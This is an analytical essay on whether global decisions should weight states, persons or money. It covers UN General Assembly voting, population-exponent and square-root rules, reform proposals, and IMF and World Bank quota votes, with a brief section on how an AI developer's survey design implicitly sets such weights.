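# Nations versus persons as the unit of weight in global aggregation

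## States and persons as units of weight

Aggregation combines many separate views into one decision. Elections aggregate the views of voters, treaty conferences those of governments, and survey averages those of respondents. Within a country, the usual rule is one vote for each adult, but no rule is standard for the world as a whole. In the UN General Assembly, India and Tuvalu, a Pacific state with fewer than 10,000 people, have one vote each. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty, most of a member's votes depend on the money it subscribes. In a world referendum, each person would have one vote. The *unit of weight* is what a procedure counts when it combines views, such as a state, a sum of money or a person, and changing it can reverse a decision even if everyone's views stay the same.

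The dispute over whether to weight nations or persons is older than the UN. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2012) traces informal work on it to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose gave the first formal treatment in 1946, while governments were still arguing about how the UN should work. Companies that build AI systems for worldwide use have faced the same problem much more recently.

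### Interests, votes and weights

The question of who should count in a global decision can mean whose interests the decision should serve, who votes, or how much each vote weighs. Answering one of these does not settle the others. For example, someone may believe that only individual people matter morally and still want governments to vote, with equal votes, because they think this arrangement is most likely to protect those individuals.

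Global Governance Forum's *Rethinking democratic representation and decision-making within the United Nations* (2021) describes the UN as "effectively a club of governments", in which the executive branch of each state appoints the diplomats who vote, and legislatures and citizens have no part. One reform plan would replace those diplomats in stages. National parliaments would choose the delegates for the first eight years, voters would elect at least half of them for the next eight, and voters would elect all of them after that. The plan would change who casts the votes, and it could work with equal or unequal weights.

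Weighting votes by population does not necessarily give people a say. If India's ambassador held 18% of the world's votes and cast them as a block, Indians who disagreed with their government would have no more voice than they have now. Global Governance Forum suggests that giving Brazil a dozen votes would allow the separate views of Brasília and the Amazon to be represented. This is true only if the votes are divided among several delegates who may vote differently.

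In a *two-tier vote*, people decide within each country, and one delegate then casts the country's whole weight. Kurz and colleagues contrast this with a parliament, where members from the same country can vote differently and so reflect disagreement within it.

### A family of rules

A country's *weight* is the number of votes it has. Its *weight per head* is that number divided by its population. Many rules for setting weights fit one formula. Write n for a country's population and w for its weight, and let

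w = n^a

with the same exponent a for every country. If a = 0, every weight is 1 whatever the population, which is one state, one vote. If a = 1, the weight equals the population, and the rule counts persons. If a = 1/2, the weight is the square root of the population. Penrose proposed this last rule because, in a two-tier vote, one person's chance of tipping the national result shrinks only with the square root of the number of voters. Multiplying every weight by the same number changes nothing, so what matters is a country's share: its own n^a divided by the sum of n^a over all countries.

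Weight per head follows by division:

w / n = n^a / n = n^(a−1)

When a country's weight is proportional to its population raised to the power a, its weight per head is proportional to population raised to the power a − 1. At a = 1, every person in the world has the same weight. For any a below 1, weight per head falls as population grows. Doubling a country's population multiplies its weight by 2^a and its weight per head by 2^(a−1), or by 1.41 and 0.71 under the square root (a = 1/2).

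The table applies the three exponents to four countries. The 2026 populations come from Worldometer's *population by country*, which uses UN Population Division figures. The last three columns give weight per person, with India's set at 1.

| Country | Population (weight at a = 1) | Square root (weight at a = 1/2) | Per head, a = 0 | Per head, a = 1/2 | Per head, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
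| India | 1,476,625,576 | 38,427 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Germany | 83,644,258 | 9,146 | 17.7 | 4.2 | 1 |
| Malta | 549,011 | 741 | 2,690 | 52 | 1 |
| Tuvalu | 9,362 | 97 | 157,700 | 397 | 1 |

A Tuvaluan has about 157,700 times the weight of an Indian under one state, one vote, 397 times the weight if states are weighted by the square root of their population, and the same weight if each person counts equally.

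If a country's weight is its population raised to the power a, India's weight is 157,700^a times Tuvalu's, and a Tuvaluan's weight is 157,700^(1−a) times an Indian's. These two ratios always multiply to 157,700, so changing the exponent can shift the disparity between the two countries but cannot remove it. Within the range from 0 to 1, a = 0 makes the states equal and the persons most unequal, while a = 1 does the reverse. The square root splits the disparity evenly, with a ratio of 397 on each side, but this arithmetic is not an argument for the rule.

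A two-tier vote can give a different result from a count of persons, even when countries have equal weight per head. Suppose the four countries vote with a = 1, that 51% of Indians favour a proposal, and that everyone in Germany, Malta and Tuvalu opposes it. India's delegate casts 95% of the total weight in favour, although only 48% of the four countries' people support the proposal. Something similar happened in the US presidential election of 2000, which Kurz and colleagues mention. George W. Bush won in the Electoral College, the body of state delegations that chooses the president, while Al Gore won more votes nationwide.

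Weight also differs from influence, which Kurz and colleagues measure as the probability of casting a vote that determines the outcome. Under the square root, India has 79% of the votes in the four-country assembly, Germany 19%, Malta 1.5% and Tuvalu 0.2%. If the threshold, meaning the share of votes needed to pass a decision, is just over half, India can pass or block anything alone, and Germany has no influence despite its 19%. If the threshold is 80%, India needs the support of either Germany or Malta, so those two have the same influence despite a twelvefold difference in weight, while Tuvalu still has none. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) likewise notes that the power of a minister voting in the Council of the EU need not match the weight of the minister's vote, and that changing the threshold alters that power considerably.

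### A dispute about weight per head

Zhao, Tanimoto and Lyu (2022), in *Standardizing Representation for Equality with a Population Seat Index*, object to using weight per head as a measure of equality because dividing by population assumes that representation should grow in proportion to it. In the regressions they collect, on 37, 111 and 192 national parliaments, the number of seats grows more slowly than population, roughly as population to the power 0.37, 0.41 and 0.39 respectively.

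One alternative to comparing seats per head is to compare a group's real population with the population that would normally merit the seats it has. Suppose a group merits seats equal to the square root of its population, so 9 people merit three seats and 16 people merit four. Only five seats exist, and the smaller group gets two while the larger gets three. The smaller group has more seats per head, 2/9 against 3/16. But two seats are the normal number for 4 people, and three are the normal number for 9. The smaller group therefore has the seats normally due to 4/9 of its members, and the larger group has those due to 9/16, so the smaller group is worse represented on this index.

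The calculation is sound, but the result depends entirely on the standard, and Zhao and colleagues support theirs largely with the sizes of existing legislatures. Their argument is weak where it treats the size of an assembly and the division of its seats as one problem. A parliament may stop growing because a thousand members cannot hold a debate, but that does not settle how Germans and Maltese should share the seats that exist. Still, the objection is a useful warning. Weight per head describes how a rule distributes votes among people, and it takes a further argument, about influence or morality, to show whether fairness requires that weight to be equal.

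Negotiators, at any rate, have often settled between the two ends of the family. Kurz and colleagues found that the weights in the Council of the EU in 2012, which the EU has since replaced, came close to n^0.47. *National Representation in International Organizations* (2006) offers a formula that predicts such exponents from the number of members N, the number of seats or votes S, and the total population P:

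a = (1/log N − 1/log S) / (1/log N − 1/log P)

With one seat for each member, S = N and a is 0. With one seat for each person, S = P and a is 1. The larger the assembly, the closer it comes to counting persons. The formula fitted both the European Parliament and the Council rather well over nearly 40 years, with no parameter adjusted to the results. For a world parliament of 193 countries, 8.3 billion people and 700 seats, it gives an exponent of about 0.26, much closer to one state, one vote than to a count of persons. This estimate is extrapolated from two European bodies, and it is a guess about what governments would agree to, not what they should agree to.

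### Why money does not fit the family

If a state's votes are proportional to its population raised to the power a, no value of a reproduces weights based on gross domestic product (GDP). According to Global Governance Forum, the four largest economies in 2019 were the United States, China, Japan and Germany. Votes based on GDP would therefore have given Germany more than India, and China more than Malta. The exponent would have to be negative to put Germany ahead of India, which has far more people, but positive to put China ahead of Malta.

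Weights of the form n^a depend only on population n, so two countries with equal populations have equal weights, however rich one of them is. With GDP as the weight, weight per head is GDP per head, so a person's weight rises with the average income of their country. GDP weights are also highly concentrated, since sixteen economies produced 76 of the world's 88 trillion dollars of GDP in 2019.

A rule can mix units. One proposal for the UN combines GDP, population and an equal share for every member.

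### How unequal states are in size

The choice of exponent matters because countries' populations differ so widely. If they were all equal, every rule in the family would give the same shares. *All countries*, a table from the French national institute for demographic studies (INED), puts the world's population in 2026 at 8.30 billion. Seven states (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) have 51% of it. Thirty-seven of the 193 UN members have fewer than a million people each, and together they have about 12 million, roughly the population of Haiti. The median member, Hungary, has 9.6 million people, while the mean is about 43 million.

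The world's population remains concentrated in the largest countries. Global Governance Forum counted fourteen countries with more than 100 million people in 2019, home to 63% of the world's population. On the 2026 figures, there are sixteen, with 65%.

Applied to all 193 UN members, the three exponents give these shares of the total vote:

| Rule | India | Seven largest states | 37 states under one million |
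|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote (a = 0) | 0.5% | 3.6% | 19% |
| Square root (a = 1/2) | 4.6% | 19% | 2.2% |
| Persons (a = 1) | 18% | 51% | 0.15% |

Weighting states by the square root of their population is formally a compromise between equal weight per state and weight proportional to population, but with actual populations it removes most of the small states' advantage. Their combined share falls from 19% under equal weighting to 2.2%, while the share of the seven largest states rises from 3.6% to 19%.

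All of these population figures are projections. According to INED, the UN's 2024 edition contains estimates up to 2023 and a medium scenario for later years. An error of 300 people in Tuvalu's population would shift the first ratio in the four-country table by about 5,000 but would not change its order of magnitude.

### One AI system for many countries

A company that offers one AI model in nearly every country also has to choose weights, usually without holding a vote. The model has a *shared default*, the behaviour it shows everyone unless someone changes it. No world electorate exists to set this default, which covers matters on which countries differ, such as how frankly to discuss religion, which requests to refuse, and what to call a disputed territory.

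The distinctions between interests, votes and weights apply here too. The relevant interests may be those of users alone or of everyone whom the system affects. The people who in effect cast the votes may be paid raters, survey respondents, government officials or the company's own staff. The weights can follow from a choice that looks purely technical. Suppose a developer surveys 1,000 people in each of 193 countries and averages the national results. This amounts to one state, one vote (a = 0), although no state took part. If the developer instead samples in proportion to population, a = 1. If it recruits whoever answers an online advertisement, the weights depend on who has internet access, speaks the language of the survey and finds the pay worthwhile. If it learns mainly from paying customers, the unit of weight moves towards money.

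A developer can reduce the problem by letting users or national authorities change some behaviours, since those behaviours then don't need a single worldwide answer. The weights still matter for behaviours the developer keeps the same everywhere, and for the many users who never change the settings.

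## The UN General Assembly: one state, one vote

All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, and Article 18(1) of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, gives each of them one vote. Article 2(1) bases the UN on "the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members".

Article 18 also requires decisions on "important questions" to win two-thirds of the members present and voting. These questions include recommendations on peace and security, elections to the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council, the admission and expulsion of members, and the budget. Other decisions need a simple majority. Under the Assembly's rules of procedure, a member that abstains does not count as voting, so a resolution can pass with fewer than half of the 193 members voting for it.

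### Sovereign equality and the bargain of 1945

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel gave the best-known defence of the equality of states in *The Law of Nations* (1758). He reasoned that people are naturally equal and have the same rights and obligations. Nations consist of people and live side by side as free persons would without a common government, so he concluded that nations are equal too, whatever their strength. He compared a small republic, which is as sovereign as the most powerful kingdom, to a dwarf, who is as much a man as a giant.

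Vattel's argument supports equal legal rights, such as a small state's right to its territory, but not equal votes, because his nations had no assembly in which some could overrule others. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, gave each member one vote but required unanimity for most decisions, so members could rarely overrule one another and weights hardly mattered. The UN kept equal votes but dropped the unanimity requirement, so the choice of weights determined who could outvote whom. Vattel's first premise is also about people, so one could just as well use it to argue for equal weight per person.

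The great powers had less philosophical reasons to accept the rule. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020), in *The General Assembly*, follow the account of Grenville Clark, an American lawyer who campaigned for a stronger Assembly. Clark thought the Big Four of 1945 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China) meant the Assembly to be mainly advisory and kept real power for the Security Council. The Charter obliges all members to carry out the Council's decisions, and any of the Council's five permanent members (the Big Four and France) can veto a substantive decision. Lopez-Claros and colleagues add that equal votes may have been a deliberate way to weaken the Assembly.

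This is a plausible inference about motives, but it fits less well with the fact that the Soviet Union held three seats in the Assembly, because Ukraine and Byelorussia had their own. This suggests that Moscow did not consider Assembly votes worthless.

The veto is not allocated by population either. According to Schwartzberg's *Revitalizing the United Nations* (2004), the five permanent members had nearly 56% of UN members' total population in 1946. They have about 25% of the world's people in 2026, according to Worldometer.

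At first, equal votes suited the United States. Through most of the 1950s, it could count on a majority, mostly its European and Latin American allies. The Soviet Union, isolated in the Assembly, cast 80 vetoes in the Security Council during the UN's first ten years, while the United States cast none until 1970. Then the colonies became independent. Twenty-two new members joined in 1960 and 1961 alone, and the majority passed to poorer and mostly smaller states.

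### How few people can make a majority

To find the smallest share of humanity whose governments can carry a vote, one can rank the 193 UN members from the smallest population to the largest. The ranking here uses Worldometer's list for 2026, leaving out territories and other places that are not UN members, such as Puerto Rico and Taiwan. If all 193 members vote, a simple majority takes 97 votes and a two-thirds majority takes 129. A group of 65 can block a two-thirds decision, because only 128 members are left to support it.

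The next step is to add up populations from the bottom of the ranking. The 65 smallest members, from Tuvalu to Eritrea, together have 78 million people. The next 32, from Georgia to Hungary, add about 207 million, and the 32 after those, from Israel to Somalia, add about 442 million. The last column of the table gives each running total as a share of the world's 8.30 billion people.

| Smallest members | What they can do | Combined population | Share of humanity |
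|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | Block a two-thirds decision | 78.0 million | 0.9% |
| 97 | Pass a decision by simple majority | 285.3 million | 3.4% |
| 129 | Pass a decision by two-thirds | 726.9 million | 8.8% |

The member states together have about 8.25 billion people. Because each state has one vote, governments of up to 96.5% of these people can lose a vote that needs a simple majority, and governments of up to 91.2% can lose one that needs two-thirds. These figures assume that each government speaks for its whole population. If each of the 97 least populous states spoke for only half of its people, governments speaking for 1.7% of humanity could carry a simple majority.

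The share of the world's population living in the least populous two-thirds of member states has barely changed in two decades. Schwartzberg calculated that in 2003 the 127 least populous of the 191 members had about 8% of all people (two-thirds of 191, rounded up, is 128). He expected the imbalance to grow as the remaining dependencies became independent, but membership has risen by only two since then.

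Such a coalition of the smallest states is not a practical concern. Schwartzberg concedes that Liechtenstein and Kiribati have very little in common and that small states seldom vote as a bloc. The bloc that could reach two-thirds in 2003 was the Group of 77, an alliance of poorer countries with 131 members and 68.6% of the votes. Five of its members, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, together have 30% of the world's people. Rich states complained that this majority was unrepresentative, but their case was stronger with money as the unit of weight than with persons.

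Under the equal rule, countries with most of the world's people can lose a vote even without a coalition of microstates against them. The seven largest countries have 51% of the world's population and seven votes, so they can lose by 186 to 7.

### Proposals to change the weights

Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, in *World Peace through World Law*, proposed weights that depended only on population. They grouped countries by population and gave each country in a group the same number of representatives. In the version that Lopez-Claros and colleagues describe, China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States would each have had 30 of 568 seats, or 5.3%. The twelve largest countries, with 2,186 million people in 1960, would have had 240 seats, or one for every 9.1 million people. The other 87, with 891 million people, would have had 311 seats, or one for every 2.9 million.

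When votes are assigned by population group, a country's vote jumps when it crosses a boundary between groups. Lopez-Claros and colleagues updated the plan for 193 members with a boundary at 70 million people, which gives Germany 1.32% of the votes and Britain 0.66%. Britain's population in 2026 is 69.93 million. If the boundary stayed the same, Britain's vote would double once its population grew by about 70,000, which would take roughly ten weeks.

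Others preferred to count money, at least for some decisions. Manno (1966), in *Selective Weighted Voting in the UN General Assembly*, suggested keeping equal votes for most business and using weights based on members' budget assessments (the shares of the UN budget that they have to pay) for selected decisions. New programmes that cost less than a cutoff, perhaps a million dollars or 1% of the last budget, would still start by equal vote. She tried out several formulas on 113 members that shared 1,000 votes, so that an equal share was 8.85:

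- In a straight-line formula, each state gets a minimum, say five votes, and further votes in proportion to what it pays above the lowest assessment. With a minimum of five, 565 of the 1,000 votes are spread equally and 435 follow money.
- In a logarithmic formula, each doubling of a state's assessment adds the same number of votes.
- In a root formula, votes rise with the square root or cube root of the assessment. A state that pays 800 times as much as another has about 28 times its votes under the square root and 9 times under the cube root.

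Schwartzberg, a political geographer, combined all three units of weight. His formula for a country's share of the vote is

W = (P + C + M) / 3

where P is the country's percentage of the population of all UN members, C is its percentage of contributions to the UN's regular budget, and M is its percentage of the membership, which is the same for everyone. With 193 members, M is 100/193, or 0.518. Three countries show how the formula works, with budget shares for 2019–2021 from Lopez-Claros and colleagues:

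- United States: (4.350 + 22.000 + 0.518) / 3 = 8.96%
- Sweden: (0.134 + 0.906 + 0.518) / 3 = 0.52%
- Kiribati: (0.002 + 0.001 + 0.518) / 3 = 0.17%

The American share of the vote would be about 17 times what it is now. Sweden, whose population is close to the median, would keep almost the same share. Kiribati would lose two-thirds of its share, the most any state could lose, because a third of all votes is always divided equally among states.

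On Schwartzberg's figures for 2003, the United States, China, Japan and India together would have gone from 2.1% of the votes to 30%. The Group of 77 would have fallen from 68.6% to 51.6%, and the rich countries of the OECD would have risen from 15.7% to 40.7%. Neither bloc could have reached two-thirds alone, and he hoped that this would force them to bargain. He saw the formula as a starting point, after which population and contributions might count double in fifteen years, and population might count for half fifteen years after that.

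The result is mixed for someone who wants to count persons, because an Indian's weight rises sharply relative to that of someone from Kiribati but not relative to an American's. One state, one vote gives an American about four times the weight of an Indian, because India has about four times as many people. Schwartzberg's formula, with the 2019–2021 budget shares, raises this to 5.7 times. Lopez-Claros and colleagues prefer to set C by a country's share of world output, half of it measured at local purchasing power, which lowers the ratio to 4.3. They recommend this version as a transitional arrangement but concede that it would reward governments for increasing population and output.

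The plans differ most where population and wealth diverge. The table gives each country's share of the vote, using figures from Lopez-Claros and colleagues and budget shares for C.

| Country | Share of population | Now | Clark and Sohn, updated | Schwartzberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.35% | 0.52% | 5.28% | 8.96% |
| India | 17.89% | 0.52% | 5.28% | 6.41% |
| Nigeria | 2.55% | 0.52% | 2.64% | 1.11% |
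| Germany | 1.10% | 0.52% | 1.32% | 2.57% |
| Liberia | 0.06% | 0.52% | 0.26% | 0.19% |

Nigeria's vote would count twice as much as Germany's under one plan and less than half as much under the other. Even states that agreed votes should be weighted would still have had to agree on what to base the weights on.

A *double majority* avoids part of that dispute by counting the same vote in two ways. A proposal passes only if it has the support of both enough states and enough population or weighted votes. Manno traces the idea to Oscar Newfang's *World Government* (1942) and to John Foster Dulles, later US Secretary of State, who suggested it for the Assembly in 1950. Schwartzberg's plan includes a version in which important decisions would need two-thirds of the weighted votes and the support of members with more than half of the population.

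If resolutions also needed a population majority, the 97 smallest members could no longer pass one alone. Large countries would find it no easier to pass resolutions, since they would still need 97 states. With all members voting, the seven largest could block any resolution if they acted together, and so could the 97 smallest. A double majority therefore protects both persons and states from being overruled, but fewer resolutions would pass.

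None of these plans came close to adoption, largely because of the Charter's amendment rule. Article 108 requires two-thirds of all members to vote for an amendment and then two-thirds to ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Schwartzberg counted 33 members that would gain weight under his formula and 158 that would lose some. Two-thirds of 191 members meant 128 votes, so even if all 33 gainers voted in favour, at least 95 states would have had to vote to reduce their own share.

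He answered that the states losing voting share would gain a stronger Assembly in return. Their combined share would fall from 83% to 38%, but the Assembly could make binding law on a limited list of global matters, and he thought that power was worth the smaller share. The trade is less attractive than it sounds, because a small state that loses a vote today can usually ignore the result, whereas under the plan it would have to obey. The permanent members would also have to ratify an Assembly that could bind them without a veto.

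Manno noted that the Assembly's committees would be an easier place to begin, because the Charter does not regulate their voting and members could experiment without amending it. But she doubted that committee voting would need to change if the final vote in the full Assembly was weighted.

### Decisions that bind

Defenders of equal votes usually argue that little depends on them, because most Assembly resolutions are recommendations. The record largely supports this. Lopez-Claros and colleagues count more than 18,000 resolutions by 2018, most of which had no tangible effect. An Assembly resolution started negotiations on a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017. None of the states with nuclear weapons signed it, and it does not bind them. The Assembly's resolutions on AI are also recommendations.

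Recommendations can still matter over time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which 48 of the 58 members at the time endorsed, helped lead to binding treaties, and Assembly resolutions strengthened independence movements in the colonies. But states chose whether to join those treaties, so equal votes in the Assembly did not impose obligations on anyone.

But it is partly circular to justify equal votes by the Assembly's advisory role. Schwartzberg doubts that any major state will let the Assembly make binding decisions until votes reflect the distribution of power. If he is right, the Assembly remains advisory partly because votes are equal.

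Some of the General Assembly's decisions take effect whether or not a state agrees, including decisions to admit, suspend or expel members. But the Assembly can make these only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto it. The Soviet Union used most of its early vetoes to keep applicants out.

Large states have no veto when the Assembly elects the ten non-permanent members of the Security Council, whose decisions bind every UN member. A Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, so seven elected members can block one even if all five permanent members support it. Seats have not been distributed in proportion to population. By 2003, according to Schwartzberg, Mauritius, with 1.2 million people, had served four years on the Council, as many as Indonesia with 211 million, and 77 members had never served. Japan had served sixteen years, or 34%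 of its time in the UN, the highest proportion of any non-permanent member, so wealth and diplomatic standing evidently affect the results even though every state has an equal vote.

One state, one vote is hardest to defend when it comes to the budget. Under Article 17, the Assembly approves the budget and decides how much each member must pay, and under Article 19, a member that falls two years behind can lose its vote. Lopez-Claros and colleagues calculate that for 2019–2021, the 129 members with the lowest assessments, just enough for the two-thirds majority a budget needs, together paid 1.633% of the budget. Those members could legally pass a budget even if the others, who pay more than 98% of it, all voted against it.

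In practice, the largest payers have been able to respond to equal voting by withholding money. In 1985, the US Congress passed an amendment by Senator Nancy Kassebaum that limited American payments to 20% of the UN budget, instead of the 25% assessed, unless members received votes on budget matters in proportion to their contributions. The Assembly kept equal votes, but in resolution 41/213 of 1986 it endorsed consensus in the committee that reviews the UN's programme and budget plans, which gave large payers an informal way to hold up spending.

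The assessments also suggest that influence over the budget has not depended on votes alone. The poorest members obtained a cut in the minimum assessment from 0.04% in 1946 to 0.001% by the 1990s. The United States has only one vote, yet its share fell from 39.87% in 1946 to 22% in 2003, when, by Schwartzberg's estimate, it produced about 30% of the world's output.

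## The IMF and the World Bank: votes by economic weight

In the General Assembly, members that together pay less than 2% of the budget could legally pass it over the objections of those that pay the rest. The IMF and the World Bank, which governments founded at the end of the Second World War, guard against this by tying votes to money. Most countries belong to all three bodies, so their governments vote under both systems.

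The IMF and the World Bank each give every member the same small number of *basic votes* and distribute the rest according to what members have subscribed.

### From IMF quota to votes

Every IMF member subscribes a sum of money, its *IMF quota*. This sum fixes what the member must contribute, guides how much it may borrow and determines most of its votes. The IMF states it in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), its unit of account, each worth about $1.42 in April 2016. The IMF calculates a member's votes as

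votes = basic votes + (IMF quota / SDR 100,000)

Basic votes make up 5.502% of all votes. About 94.5% of the total therefore follows money, and the remainder follows one state, one vote.

The United States has the largest IMF quota, about SDR 83 billion, and Tuvalu has the smallest, SDR 2.5 million, according to the IMF. The IMF's *Appendix IV. Executive Directors and voting power* lists 831,407 votes for the United States in April 2017, or 16.53% of the total, so all members together had about 5.03 million votes. Some 276,700 of these were basic votes, divided equally among the 189 members at the time, which gave each member 1,464. Tuvalu's quota adds only 25 votes, for a total of 1,489.

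The table uses these votes and UN population projections for 2026. The dates differ, but voting shares have hardly moved since 2017.

| Member | Basic votes | Votes from IMF quota | Share of all votes | Votes per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,464 | 829,943 | 16.53% | 2,380 |
| China | 1,464 | 304,830 | 6.09% | 217 |
| Belgium | 1,464 | 64,107 | 1.30% | 5,570 |
| Tuvalu | 1,464 | 25 | 0.03% | 159,000 |

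A Tuvaluan has about 67 times the weight of an American at the IMF, compared with about 37,000 times in the General Assembly. Nearly all of the IMF gap comes from basic votes. Without them, Tuvalu would have 2,670 votes per million people, only slightly more than the United States.

Basic votes make little difference to larger countries, whose votes depend mostly on economic weight. A Belgian has about 26 times the weight of a Chinese person. *A Challenging Imperative* (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025) reports that advanced economies have 15% of the world's people and 60% of the votes. On average, a person in an advanced economy therefore has about 8.5 times the weight of a person elsewhere. Germany's IMF quota matches that of all of Africa, which has nearly twenty times as many people.

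Basic votes, which every member receives equally, once made up a larger share of the total. Colodenco and colleagues put that share at 11.3% when the IMF began and at about 16% in the late 1950s, after new members had joined without a general increase in quotas. Each member had a fixed 250 basic votes, so their share shrank as quotas grew, to about 2% just before 2008. A reform agreed that year roughly tripled basic votes and fixed them as a percentage of total votes, so growth in quotas no longer reduces their share. According to the IMF, Tuvalu had 268 votes before the reform took effect and 755 afterwards. Its share of the total rose from 0.01% to 0.03%.

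About two dozen elected executive directors cast the members' votes on everyday business. The largest members each have their own director, while the others form groups that share one. In 2017, a single director cast the votes of Belgium, Armenia, Israel, Moldova and several other countries. Armenia had 2,752 votes, and Belgium had 65,571. Armenia's influence therefore depended less on its own votes than on persuading the director to cast the group's votes as Armenia wished.

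### The formula behind the IMF quota

Since 2008, the IMF has used a formula to calculate what each member's share of all IMF quotas ought to be:

calculated share = (0.50 GDP + 0.30 openness + 0.15 variability + 0.05 reserves)^0.95

Each variable is the member's percentage of the world total, and the IMF rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

- *GDP* is a three-year average. It combines GDP at market exchange rates (60%) with GDP at purchasing power parity (40%), which adjusts for the lower prices in poorer countries.
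- *Openness* is the sum of a country's current payments to and receipts from the rest of the world, averaged over five years.
- *Variability* measures how far current receipts and net capital flows stray from their trend over 13 years. It is meant to capture how exposed a country is to the crises that the IMF lends for.
- *Reserves* are official holdings of foreign currency, gold and similar assets, averaged over a year.

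A country with 4% of world GDP at market rates and 6% at purchasing power parity has a blended GDP share of 4.8%. If it also has 3% of world openness, 2% of variability and 8% of reserves, the sum in brackets is 2.4 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.4, or 4.0%.

The exponent 0.95, called the *compression factor*, works like the exponent a in the population rules but applies to economic weight instead of population. Because it is very close to 1, it compresses differences between members only a little. A ratio of 2,000 to 1 between two members becomes about 1,370 to 1.

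Population affects the result only through GDP, because it is not one of the four variables. People in richer countries therefore count for more. Greater use of purchasing power parity would bring the result closer to a count of persons, since it raises measured GDP in 142 of the 190 countries that Colodenco and colleagues examined.

Openness has the opposite effect, because it favours small, rich trading and financial centres. If members adopted the calculated shares, Luxembourg would gain 0.41 percentage points and Indonesia 0.37, although Indonesia has about 400 times as many people. The poorest quarter of members would fall from 3.44% of IMF quotas to 2.85%, and sub-Saharan Africa from 3.53% to 2.72%. Applying the formula strictly would correct China's share but reduce the weight of many of the world's poorest people.

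The formula only guides negotiations. The United States has a calculated share of 14.8% but holds 17.4% of IMF quotas, while China has a calculated share of 14.6% but holds 6.4%. One reason for the gap is that, on average, about 70% of past increases were distributed in proportion to existing quotas, which preserved the existing distribution. According to research cited by Colodenco and colleagues, the variables and weights of the 1944 formula were chosen to produce shares on which the major economies had already agreed.

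### The 85% threshold and the American veto

Many IMF decisions, including those on loans, need only a simple majority of the votes, but major ones need 70% or 85%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. A change in IMF quotas needs 85%. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, so the other 190 members together cannot reach that threshold without it.

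No other single member has this veto. Japan and China together have about 12% and could not block a change, while the euro area and Britain could if they voted together. Because a veto requires a minimum share, a modest difference in votes can decide whether a member has one. If votes followed the calculated shares, China would have 13.84% and the United States 13.99%, which is about a sixth less than it has now and too little for a veto.

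Colodenco and colleagues accept this as a practical limit and consider only reforms that keep the US and euro area vetoes and give China none. They quote Paulo Nogueira Batista, a former IMF executive director: "veto power is used to protect veto power". One of their proposals raises the weight of GDP from 50% to 85%, drops openness and reserves, and lowers the compression exponent to 0.903.

Amending the Articles of Agreement, the IMF's founding treaty, requires 85% of the votes and three-fifths of the members, a double majority of money and states. The rule has no similar safeguard for a majority of the world's people. With 191 members, an amendment needs the support of 115, so any 77 can block one, however little they have paid in. Based on the populations of UN members, the 77 smallest would represent between 0.9% and 3.4% of humanity.

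In practice, the required share of votes has been harder to reach than the required number of members. In December 2010, the IMF's governors approved a package that gave more weight to countries such as Brazil, China and Mexico. Key parts of it required an amendment accepted by 113 members with 85% of the votes. The United States had still not accepted it by March 2014 (Congressional Research Service, *IMF Reforms*, 2014), and the amendment did not take effect until January 2016.

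### The World Bank

The World Bank's main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, uses a similar system. Each of its 189 members has one vote for each share it owns, plus 857 basic votes. Together, the members' basic votes make up 5.55% of all votes, according to the World Bank's *EDS15 IBRD Voting Power*. Palau, which owns 16 shares, has 873 votes.

The World Bank's formula for judging whether members hold the right number of shares is simpler than the IMF's. GDP counts for 80%, and contributions to the International Development Association (IDA), the bank's fund for the poorest countries, count for 20%. As in the IMF's formula, a compression factor narrows the differences between members, and population is not counted. The IDA component, however, rewards governments for money they have given, not just for their potential ability to give.

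The World Bank's *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries* lists the votes as of 16 April 2026. The last column of the table shows those votes divided by projected 2026 populations. The low-income group is the 25 members that the bank classifies as low-income, which together have roughly 770 million people.

| Member or group | Votes | Share of all votes | Votes per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
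| United States | 466,319 | 15.98% | 1,340 |
| Japan | 200,742 | 6.88% | 1,640 |
| China | 167,716 | 5.75% | 119 |
| India | 86,032 | 2.95% | 58 |
| 25 low-income members | 58,437 | 2.00% | 76 |
| Tuvalu | 1,359 | 0.05% | 145,000 |

An American has about 18 times the weight of the average person in the low-income group and 23 times the weight of an Indian. Ethiopia has even fewer votes per person than India, with 2,686 for about 139 million people, or 19 per million. Basic votes raise Ethiopia's votes per person less than Tuvalu's because Ethiopia has far more people. Basic votes make up more than a third of the low-income group's votes, but the group has only 2% of all votes, although it has 9% of the world's people.

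An amendment to the bank's Articles needs 85% of the votes, so the United States alone can block one, with less than a percentage point to spare. India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together have about 47% of the world's people but 13.1% of the bank's votes, so they cannot block an amendment even if they all vote against it.

### Reform from 2023 to 2026

In December 2023, the IMF completed its sixteenth general review of quotas and decided to raise every member's quota by 50%, which enlarges the fund but leaves the shares unchanged. Even this increase was still awaiting domestic approvals in April 2026, according to a statement by the chair of the International Monetary and Financial Committee, the group of ministers that steers the IMF (IMF, 2026). The United States was among the members that had not ratified it, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026), which monitors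 the IMF and the World Bank.

Members had asked the IMF's executive board to develop ways of redistributing quota shares, including a new formula, by June 2025. The Bretton Woods Project (2025) reported that ministers put this off until spring 2026 and reduced the task to a set of principles. Ministers endorsed the resulting Diriyah Guiding Principles (IMF 2026) in April 2026. Under the eight principles, none of which mentions population, quotas should "better reflect members' relative positions in the world economy", the poorest members' shares should be protected, and no member should face "excessive change" in a single review.

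These aims are hard to combine. Raising China's actual share to its calculated share would more than double it. Every point China gains must come from other members, mainly rich and middle-income ones if the poorest are protected. The principles include no rule for ranking the aims when they conflict, which may be one reason governments could agree on them.

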